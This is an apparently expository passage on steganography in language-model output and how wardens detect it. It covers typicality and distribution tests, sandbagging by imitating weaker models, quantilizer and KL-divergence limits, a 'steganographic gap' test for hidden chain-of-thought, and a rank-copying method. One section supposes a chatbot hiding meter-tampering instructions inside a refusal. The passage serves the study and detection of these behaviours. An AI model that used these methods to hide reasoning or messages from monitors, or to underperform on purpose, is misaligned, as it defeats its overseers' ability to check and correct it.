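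The gap between 300 and 400 lets Alice hide extra bits. She could number the texts that pass, which are those with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ or more, and hide bits by choosing one. The probabilities of all texts add up to one, so at most 2⁴⁰⁰ texts can pass, which limits her to 400 bits. The actual number is smaller because most of the probability belongs to texts with a surprisal near 300. Under the normal approximation, about 2³⁸⁶ texts pass, so she could hide up to 386 bits.

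But nearly all of those texts lie just inside the limit, where innocent letters are rare. If C is the reference model's distribution and Q is the distribution of Alice's letters, then

entropy of Q = average surprisal of her letters under C − D(Q‖C).

She can hide at most as many bits as the entropy of Q. Her average surprisal is about 398 bits, so the divergence is about 12 bits, and a single letter gives the warden odds of roughly 4,000 to 1. The plausibility check discards this evidence because it records only that the letter passed.

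A *typicality check* uses more of the evidence by comparing each letter's surprisal with the value expected of innocent text. The company TokenRhythm Technologies built one in *API-TAIL* (2026) to find out whether sellers of access to a language model secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. For the token at position t, let sₜ be its surprisal, Hₜ the entropy of the next-token distribution, and σₜ² the variance of the surprisal under that distribution. The letter's score is

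z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

For text drawn from the model, z is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Alice's 386-bit letters would have a z of about 3.3, and *API-TAIL* counts any text with z above 3 as atypical.

This check removes her extra capacity. By the entropy formula, if she has to keep her average surprisal at 300 bits, she can hide at most 300 − D(Q‖C) bits, so any departure from the reference distribution reduces her capacity. But the check doesn't detect every departure. The table below gives the figures for 100 tokens of the four-token model, with a minimum probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰.

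| How Alice picks tokens | Average surprisal (bits) | Most she can hide (bits) | Average z | Letters above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 185 | 185 | 0 | 99% |
| Temperature 2 | 199 | 196 | 2.4 | 53% |
| All four equally often | 218 | 200 | 5.4 | 1% |
| Only b (81%) and c (19%) | 185 | 70 | 0 | 100% |

The letters in the last row pass both checks, although they don't contain a single a.

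*API-TAIL* also includes a step that this warden should leave out. Honest sellers run the same model at different, undisclosed temperatures, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and measures z against that fit. This would make Alice's temperature-2 letters look normal. A warden who knows the reference model's settings has no reason to allow for other temperatures.

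The third check compares many outputs with the whole distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether a set of texts from the suspect service and a set from the reference model could have come from the same distribution. One version counts the positions at which two texts match. If the sources are the same, texts from different sets should match as often as texts from the same set. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one text from the service for each prompt. It generates many texts locally, typically 100, gives each text a score based on how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, and finds where the service's text places among them. If the sources are the same, every place is equally likely.

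With enough samples, a comparison of this kind can in principle find any difference between two distributions, but with few samples it may find very little. *API-TAIL* tested audits of 200 requests, 10 percent of which another model had answered. When answers were short, adapted versions of the two comparison tests never detected the main substitute models, while the typicality check detected them in 33 percent of audits for one claimed model and 89 percent for the other. With longer answers, the typicality check's rates rose to 69 and 100 percent. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9 percent of audits.

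All the tests had to allow for many possible honest settings, which weakened them. The prison warden knows the settings, so he should do better, but the results depend heavily on how much the two models differ. At 10 percent substitution, the typicality check caught a model from another company in at least 99 percent of audits. When the substitute was an earlier release of the claimed model, hosted by its developer and giving longer answers, the check caught it in none of the audits, even with 400 requests.

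If Alice matches the distribution exactly and uses fresh key material for every letter, none of the three checks can detect her, no matter how many letters the warden collects.

### Imitation from samples or a description

If Alice cannot compute the reference model's probabilities but can draw samples from it on request, she can hide her message by rejection sampling. Her text still matches the model's distribution exactly, but she hides the message at a lower rate. If she has only a fixed collection of the model's texts, she has to estimate the distribution.

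This is easy for the four-token model. If Alice estimates the probabilities from 1,000 tokens, the average divergence is about 0.002 bits per token, so the warden would need about 4,600 tokens of her text to gather 10 bits of evidence. But a real language model has a different distribution after every context, and Alice will never have seen most of these contexts. She has to train an imitator and hope it generalizes the same way as the original.

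In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such training works. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on the answers of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. They could adjust the larger model's score by changing a single number that controlled how strongly the training affected it. The test had 1,985 problems in mathematics, programming, multiple-choice reasoning and the use of software tools.

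The larger model, which normally got 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, came within 1.9 percentage points of the requested score on average. But its mistakes differed from the small model's. At the same overall accuracy, the larger model still solved 41 percent of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15 percent for the small one. Its wrong answers also favoured one letter. Among questions it had originally answered correctly, the most common letter made up 46 percent of its new errors, compared with 27 percent for the small model.

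A warden could detect this difference after about 50 errors. He would expect around 14 on the small model's most frequent letter but find 23, about three standard deviations more. At the lowest scores, 97 percent of the errors fell on D.

Individual answers looked normal. Two people classified the mistakes in 740 transcripts by type, such as a calculation error or a misunderstanding, and found the same mix in both models. The imitation was also much better on tool use, where answers are structured commands and errors cannot collect on a single letter. There, the two models' error types had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.09, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Gan and colleagues tested only models of at most 9 billion parameters and ran each configuration once, so the exact figures could change with another run.

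Training on the small model's full probabilities gives the imitator more information than training on its answers alone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. Testers who had the smaller model for comparison put the chance that the larger one was hiding its ability at 25 percent. When they were allowed to train the larger model, they raised their estimate to 96 percent.

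A description of the weaker model is a much poorer guide. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored 99.0 percent on mathematics problems whether its instructions described a strong student or a weak one. Newer models respond to such instructions but can't control the result. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work at a stated percentage of their ability on the multiple-choice questions:

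| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |

When asked to score 20 percent, Claude scored 1.2 percent. Somebody who always answered D would score about 24 percent, so only a model that recognizes the right answers and avoids them could score this low.

Models also fail to reproduce much simpler distributions from a description. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent. Each number from the first test gives, on average, at least 4.4 bits of evidence against a uniform source, so three numbers would usually be enough for the warden to detect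 the model. The sampler draws properly at random in such a test, but the model assigns the numbers unequal probabilities.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) also found that models understood the requested distributions but didn't sample from them correctly. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on a range of statistical distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed none of the tests. When a model produced 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7 percent.

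Despite these failures, a model with outside help might still match the reference model exactly. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues showing that frontier models can convert random seeds into samples from a target distribution, although they sample badly without seeds. An encrypted message looks random, so it could serve as the seed. The model would still need the reference model's probabilities at every token, and a description of the reference model's style doesn't provide them.

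### A ceiling on every output

Several proposals for safer AI systems use a distribution that people already trust to constrain a capable system. They were mostly designed to prevent harmful actions, but they also limit hidden messages.

The *quantilizer* is one of the oldest such proposals. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to systems that maximize a numerical goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a trusted source's distribution over actions, ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1/1000, it picks from the best thousandth of what the trusted source would do.

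No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If q is 0.001 and the trusted distribution produces a disastrous action once in a billion times, the quantilizer produces one at most once in a million. Nobody has to identify the disaster in advance, because the limit holds for every set of actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected them.

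The same ceiling limits what Alice can hide. Suppose that she wants to send an m-bit message that depends only on the context, such as a fact from the prompt. Bob's decoder divides all possible letters among the 2ᵐ messages. A letter from the reference model therefore decodes to a particular message with probability 2⁻ᵐ, on average over the messages. Alice can multiply this probability by 1/q at most, and to reach Bob reliably she has to bring it close to 1. So

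m ≤ log₂(1/q),

which is about 10 bits for q = 1/1000. The gap formula m − H gives the same answer, since a message fixed by its context has H = 0. Alice can reach the limit by ranking first all the letters that decode to her message, which make up about a thousandth of the distribution.

With exact matching, she could hide up to 300 bits in the same letter. The ceiling rules this out because it must hold for the actual key and message, and given those, exact matching can make some letters 2³⁰⁰ times as likely.

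This limit doesn't apply to a truly random message. If Bob decodes an honest sender's letter, he also gets 300 random bits, but he learns nothing from them about what the sender knows.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, get a similar ceiling from several models, of which at least s are safe. Nobody needs to know which ones. In each round, their algorithm picks one of the k models at random, draws a text from it, and looks up the probability that every model gives that text. It then accepts the text with probability

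(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

The algorithm returns nothing after R rejections. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of any kind of unsafe output is at most R times its average probability under the s safest models. They also show that a response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 10 bits for R = 1,000.

In an example with three models and s = 2, two models are identical copies of the reference model, and the third always writes one particular 100-token letter that contains its message. That letter has probability 1 under the third model and about 2⁻³⁰⁰ under each copy, so the algorithm accepts it with probability about 3 × 2⁻³⁰⁰. An ordinary letter has probability p under each copy and 0 under the third model. Its two smallest values are 0 and p, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 3/4.

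A reader might find nothing suspicious in the third model's letter, but that model's own probabilities show that it is suspicious. This works only because the algorithm has access to those probabilities and draws the samples itself. If Alice ran the sampler and hid her message in the draw, the probabilities would look ordinary. Kalai and colleagues also warn that honest language models may agree so rarely that the algorithm often returns nothing.

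### Limits on the average

Developers who train language models with rewards often limit the KL divergence between the trained model and an earlier one. A limit of B bits also restricts a message fixed by its context to about B bits, but only on average. Unlike a ceiling on every output, a 10-bit limit on the divergence would let Alice write ordinary text in 99 percent of cases and hide 1,000 bits in the remaining 1 percent, if the letters were long enough.

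A limit on total variation distance is weaker still, since a distance of 0.01 would let her send any message in 1 percent of cases. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward. This is bad if the reward is flawed, even if the trusted distribution is perfect.

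Their main concern is a limit on KL divergence from a model that only imitates the trusted source. Suppose the trusted source is a group of careful people who would never take a certain action, the imitator gives that action a tiny probability, and the trained system copies the imitator exactly. The system's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is tiny. But the system's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes the action they never would.

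Training can amplify this error. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every program consistent with past behaviour, and more weight to shorter programs. One such program copies the people until some simple event first happens, then pursues the reward. This program fits the past data and needs only a little extra code, so the imitator has to give it some weight. Once the event happens, the system can switch to pursuing the reward. The switch adds to the KL divergence only once, by roughly the length of the extra code, however long the system continues. More training data hardly helps, because new simple events keep occurring.

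Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The trained system played a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens, and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, because it stopped restraining the system once the system found a strategy with a high enough reward. So they set a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits).

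With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, the system did the same less consistently. If a system always behaves a certain way within a 10-nat budget, the imitator must behave that way with a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

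Longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies under the same total budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. A low average per token therefore gives little assurance if the total is large enough to allow a switch in behaviour.

This objection applies to a warden who trusts the reference model only as a stand-in for careful people. It doesn't affect a warden who trusts the model itself, because he measures the limit from the model he holds. *Embedded Agency* raises the same question about quantilizers when it discusses where the trusted distribution comes from.

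Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the *lowest* probability assigned to it by any sufficiently credible explanation of the past. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the credible ones, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

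### Enforcing a limit, and what it costs

The warden can't tell from samples whether Alice respects a ceiling. Suppose one sender draws honest letters from the reference model, while another hides 300 bits in each letter by exact matching. The first sender's ratio is 1 for every letter, and the second's can reach 2³⁰⁰ once we fix the key and message, but their letters have the same distribution. Passing all three checks is therefore no evidence that a ceiling is in force.

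Paul Christiano's *informed oversight* problem is a more general version of this difficulty. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent B that rewards another agent, A, for its actions. Even if B is smarter, A may know something about how it produced an action that B can't work out from the action alone. A's best strategy for earning rewards can then differ from what B wants. The LessWrong version mentions two attempted solutions. B could look at A's reasoning, which requires B to understand how A works, or B could reward A for choosing its action in a provably random way, which doesn't seem to generalize well.

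When letters are supposed to come from a known reference model, the warden can more simply make the draws himself. He generates 1,000 letters from the model with his own random numbers and lets Alice choose one. Her choice can make no letter more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model, and it carries at most 10 bits, whatever key she shares with Bob. The warden doesn't have to inspect her probabilities or her reasoning.

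The bits that the limit allows still add up over many letters. At 10 bits each, 13 letters can carry a 128-bit key, and 1,000 letters can carry 10,000 bits. To keep the total for 1,000 letters down to 10 bits, he would have to limit each letter to 0.01 bits, so Alice could make no letter more than 0.7 percent more likely than it is under the reference model. Applying the factor of 1,000 to each *token* instead of each letter would allow 10 bits per token, which is more than the 3 bits of entropy that a token has in the example, so the limit would hardly restrict hidden messages.

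The number of bits is also not a good measure of harm. If Alice and Bob have agreed on 1,000 plans in advance, Alice needs only 10 bits to tell Bob which one to use and one bit to tell him to start.

The ceiling limits useful work by the same factor as it limits hidden messages. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, Alice may be able to solve it nearly every time by picking the right attempt. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, she can succeed at most once in 1,000, even if she knows the answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this objection to systems that optimize less strongly, arguing that such limits restrict all planning and execution and are unlikely to be worth the loss in performance.

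## Judging hidden content without a known cover distribution

A warden who holds the reference model knows exactly how innocent letters are distributed, but often nobody knows this. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. A model could hide part of its reasoning there and read it back later, acting as both Alice and Bob. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that defining a cover distribution for such text is circular. To collect innocent samples, the warden would first have to recognize the ones with hidden content. He can't safely borrow samples from another model either, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models.

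Without a cover distribution, Cachin's divergence is undefined, and the cover machine in Hopper and colleagues' game has nothing to sample from. The warden could ask another model whether the text looks suspicious, but this test can miss a well-hidden message that looks normal and flag strange text that is harmless. OpenAI's o3, for example, has produced reasoning with very odd word choices, and it is unclear whether they are a code or a by-product of training.

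### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose watching what readers do with the text. They compare Bob, who can decode it, with a *Sentinel*, a trusted reader of similar ability who can't. The warden sets both the same task, first without the text and then with it. If the text helps Bob more than it helps the Sentinel, it contains something only Bob can use.

Let X be the information that comes with the task, Y the correct answer and Z the suspect text. A function u scores each response, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a reader with a set V of possible strategies, let U(X) be the highest average score that any strategy in V achieves from X alone, and U(X, Z) the highest with the text as well. The text's usable information for that reader is

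I = U(X, Z) − U(X).

It is never negative, because a reader can always ignore the text. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two readers,

Δ = I(Bob) − I(Sentinel),

and the normalized gap is Δ / I(Bob), the share of the text's usefulness to Bob that the Sentinel misses.

Suppose one of two prison gates will be open tonight, each with probability 1/2, and only Alice knows which. Both readers try to name the open gate, and without a letter each is right half the time.

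| Alice's letter | Bob right | Sentinel right | Bob's gain (points) | Sentinel's gain (points) | Gap (points) | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the gate | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Hides the gate, but the visible words give a hint | 100% | 60% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Names the gate openly | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, Alice can use the one-bit coupling with a one-time pad, which no test on the text can detect. But Bob has the pad, so he can decode the gate from the letter, and his answer reveals that he has done so. If the warden repeats the test with ten new gates and letters, Bob names the right gate all ten times, which would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if he were guessing.

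The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, not on how many bits it contains. One bit about the gate is enough to produce the largest possible gap, while a thousand bits that are irrelevant to the task produce none.

Anwar and colleagues also recover the older definition as a special case, in which the task is to say whether a text carries a message. They assume that Bob always knows, so his gain is one half. The best possible Sentinel's gain is half the total variation distance between stegotext and cover, so the normalized gap is 1 minus that distance. For Alice's crude scheme, with a distance of 0.2, the gap is 0.8. This connects the two approaches, but the warden again needs innocent samples to set this task.

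For any other task, he needs control over the readers instead. He must intercept the text, replay it to both of them, and observe their responses safely. He also needs a task with known answers on which the hidden information has an effect during the test, because the measured gap between the readers is zero if Bob waits a month before acting.

### Tests with planted codes

None of the experiments used a perfectly secure scheme. Anwar and colleagues planted simpler codes to check whether the gap behaves as it should.

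In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote its reasoning on school math problems. A second copy of the model, acting as the Sentinel, received the same reasoning with some words in Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The first copy always saw the plain reasoning, which raised its accuracy from 32 to 91 percent.

| Words in cipher | Sentinel's accuracy with the reasoning | Gap (points) | Normalized gap |
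|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.7% | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 67.3% | 23.9 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 39.2% | 51.6 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 27.6% | 59.2 | 1.00 |

The experimenters created this difference themselves by showing the two copies different texts, so the result confirms the arithmetic more than it demonstrates detection.

In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained small models to keep track of coin flips in code, without writing "heads" or "tails". One model used "Sun" and "Moon", and another chose between "Sun" and "East" for heads and between "Moon" and "West" for tails. The four-word model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had learned no code words, but only 0.29 when the Sentinel was the two-word model.

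The gap can also be used as a training signal. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a paraphrasing model for shrinking the gap without making the four-word model's answers worse. The Sentinel's gain rose from about 4 to 48 points, and the normalized gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. An ordinary paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers left the normalized gap at 0.91.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. When Rot13 scrambled all the words in the reasoning but left the numbers readable, the gap was 2.5 points for predicting answers on a harder set of questions and 37 points for detecting whether that same reasoning mentioned being tested.

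### A code, or just a better reader?

Bob may get more from a text than a weaker reader simply because he is more capable. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden message, in which the answer is 0 or 1 and the text is that number plus random noise. A reader who answers 1 whenever the sum exceeds ½ is right 69 percent of the time, 19 percentage points more than a weaker reader who always answers 1.

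They reply that every definition needs a point of comparison, and that a false alarm of this kind shows the warden picked an unsuitable Sentinel. The warden should try several Sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists with the most capable ones, a code becomes the more likely explanation.

This helps, but their own results show how hard it is to judge whether a Sentinel is suitable. They trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters while it wrote programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input. After 5,000 training examples, the trained model could recover the secret input from the reasoning 87 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary GPT-4.1 and only 30 percent for the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given ciphered text, so its larger gap from the trained model is partly due to refusals.

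The normalized gap can also mislead. With 6,000 examples, it rose from 0.65 to 1.00 for GPT-5, but the trained model now recovered only 24 percent of the secrets, and the gap in percentage points fell from 56 to 24.

A weak Sentinel can also make the gap too small. In the mathematics experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Sentinel gained more from plain reasoning than the larger model did, because it started from only 15 percent accuracy. The gap was −19 points, which could have offset the effect of a real code.

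An unfamiliar style can have the opposite effect. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to signal a loan applicant's nationality in six ways, such as always writing "employment" for one nationality and "job" for the other. Nationality decided every loan, but a reader could predict about 70 percent of the decisions from the financial details alone. The trained reader was always right, and its lead over the Sentinel ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six codes. When the code was in the capitalization of headings, the Sentinel was right only 48 percent of the time, worse than if it had relied on the finances alone. Rewriting the summary in its own style first raised its accuracy to 65 percent and closed about a third of the gap.

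In the gate example, the warden could find out whether Bob relies on a code by taking away his pad, which removes the key but leaves his ability unchanged. A model that reads its own reasoning may have no separate key to remove. If it is also more capable than every available Sentinel, a persistent gap between them could come from either a code or the model's better understanding.

A model that knows about the test may also perform badly on purpose to hide the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder here than in ordinary tests, because ignoring the text completely would look suspicious and the model would have to match a Sentinel whose ability it doesn't know.

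A gap of zero doesn't rule out a hidden message either. Suppose Alice names the wrong gate whenever the yard lamp is on, which is half of all nights. If the warden's test leaves out the lamp, Bob is right only half the time and the gap is zero. On the night of the escape, he looks at the lamp and knows the gate. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message goes undetected, though each task the warden adds can only reduce the number of undetected messages.

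### Unreadable text and hidden text

The normalized gap measures whether a text is useful only to Bob, not whether it looks innocent, so even an openly encrypted letter could have a gap of 1. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as synonyms, but *NEST* (2026) objects to this broad usage and reserves "steganographic" for cases in which the hiding is itself concealed.

The distinction affects how worried a developer should be. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compare three abilities: hiding a given message in innocent text, reasoning in an obvious code, and reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. Models learned the first two fairly easily. With most kinds of visible text, they learned the third only from worked examples, and it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training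 as hiding a message. As of September 2026, nobody had observed this third ability in a production model.

The test also works without a cover distribution. It compares a model's accuracy on a hidden calculation with its accuracy when it must answer immediately. This comparison needs no Sentinel because the model serves as its own control. In one case, GPT-5.5 recorded a 24-step calculation in its choice of items while trying different ways to pack a knapsack. It got 92 percent of the final answers right, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer immediately, so it must have been using the hidden record. A separate model judged whether the text looked innocent.

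### A text inside another of the same length

In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) present a method that produces readable text but has no proof of security. They avoid formal models of steganography because these rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as knowing the exact plausibility of every possible text.

The *Calgacus* method hides a text by copying its token ranks. A language model ranks each token of the secret text among the possible next tokens, where 1 is the most likely. Starting from a secret prompt, the model then generates a new text by choosing the token with the recorded rank at each position. One secret text begins "The current government has repeatedly failed", with the ranks 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. After a prompt about roast boar with mint sauce, the same ranks produce the start of a recipe. Bob knows the prompt, so he can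 recover the ranks from the recipe and regenerate the original text.

The result is readable because most tokens in ordinary prose have low ranks. Norelli and Bronstein compared 300 such texts with 1,000 real Reddit posts, all cut to 85 tokens. Under Llama 3, the probability of every hidden-message text fell within the range of the real posts, so a plausibility check that accepts those posts would also accept Alice's texts.

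But the ranks come from the secret text and don't depend on how certain the model is in the new one. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 percent. Alice writes it only if the next recorded rank is 1, and only about 40 percent of the ranks were 1 in a news article that Norelli and Bronstein analyzed. At that rate, she avoids the obvious word at such positions about 60 percent of the time, while ordinary sampling would avoid it at most 5 percent of the time. Each such position gives the warden at least 1.65 bits of evidence on average, so six are enough for odds of nearly 1,000 to 1. He hardly needs the secret prompt for this, since "Caesar" is the obvious word after almost any prompt.

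In contexts where many words are possible, Alice makes the opposite error and picks the most likely word too often. The total probability of her text can therefore look ordinary even though its tokens follow the wrong distribution. A detector in *STEALTH* (2026) includes a measurement that should expose this. It maps each token to a random point in that token's piece of the interval from 0 to 1. Under honest sampling, these points are uniformly distributed. If the pieces are in order of rank and "Caesar" fills the interval up to 0.95, about 60 percent of Alice's points would land above 0.95.

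Alice can't fix the method by encrypting her message first. Encrypted text is unpredictable, so its tokens have large rank numbers and the visible text becomes nonsense, as it did when Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of random-looking characters. If she compresses the secret with the model first, a perfectly secure encoder can hide it in a letter of about the same length.

Norelli and Bronstein also describe a use that shows how much the steganographic gap depends on the Sentinel. A customer asks a company's chatbot how to tamper with a gas meter. The company's private model writes the instructions. The company then hides them in a polite refusal, using a public model to compute the ranks. The chatbot's visible reasoning serves as the prompt, so the customer can recover the instructions at home with the public model.

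If the task is to explain how to tamper with the meter, the refusal helps the customer a lot but doesn't help a Sentinel who only reads it. But the warden has access to the question, the prompt and the model. Once he tells the Sentinel how to decode the refusal, the gap between what the customer and the Sentinel gain from it falls to zero, although the text and the instructions hidden in it haven't changed.
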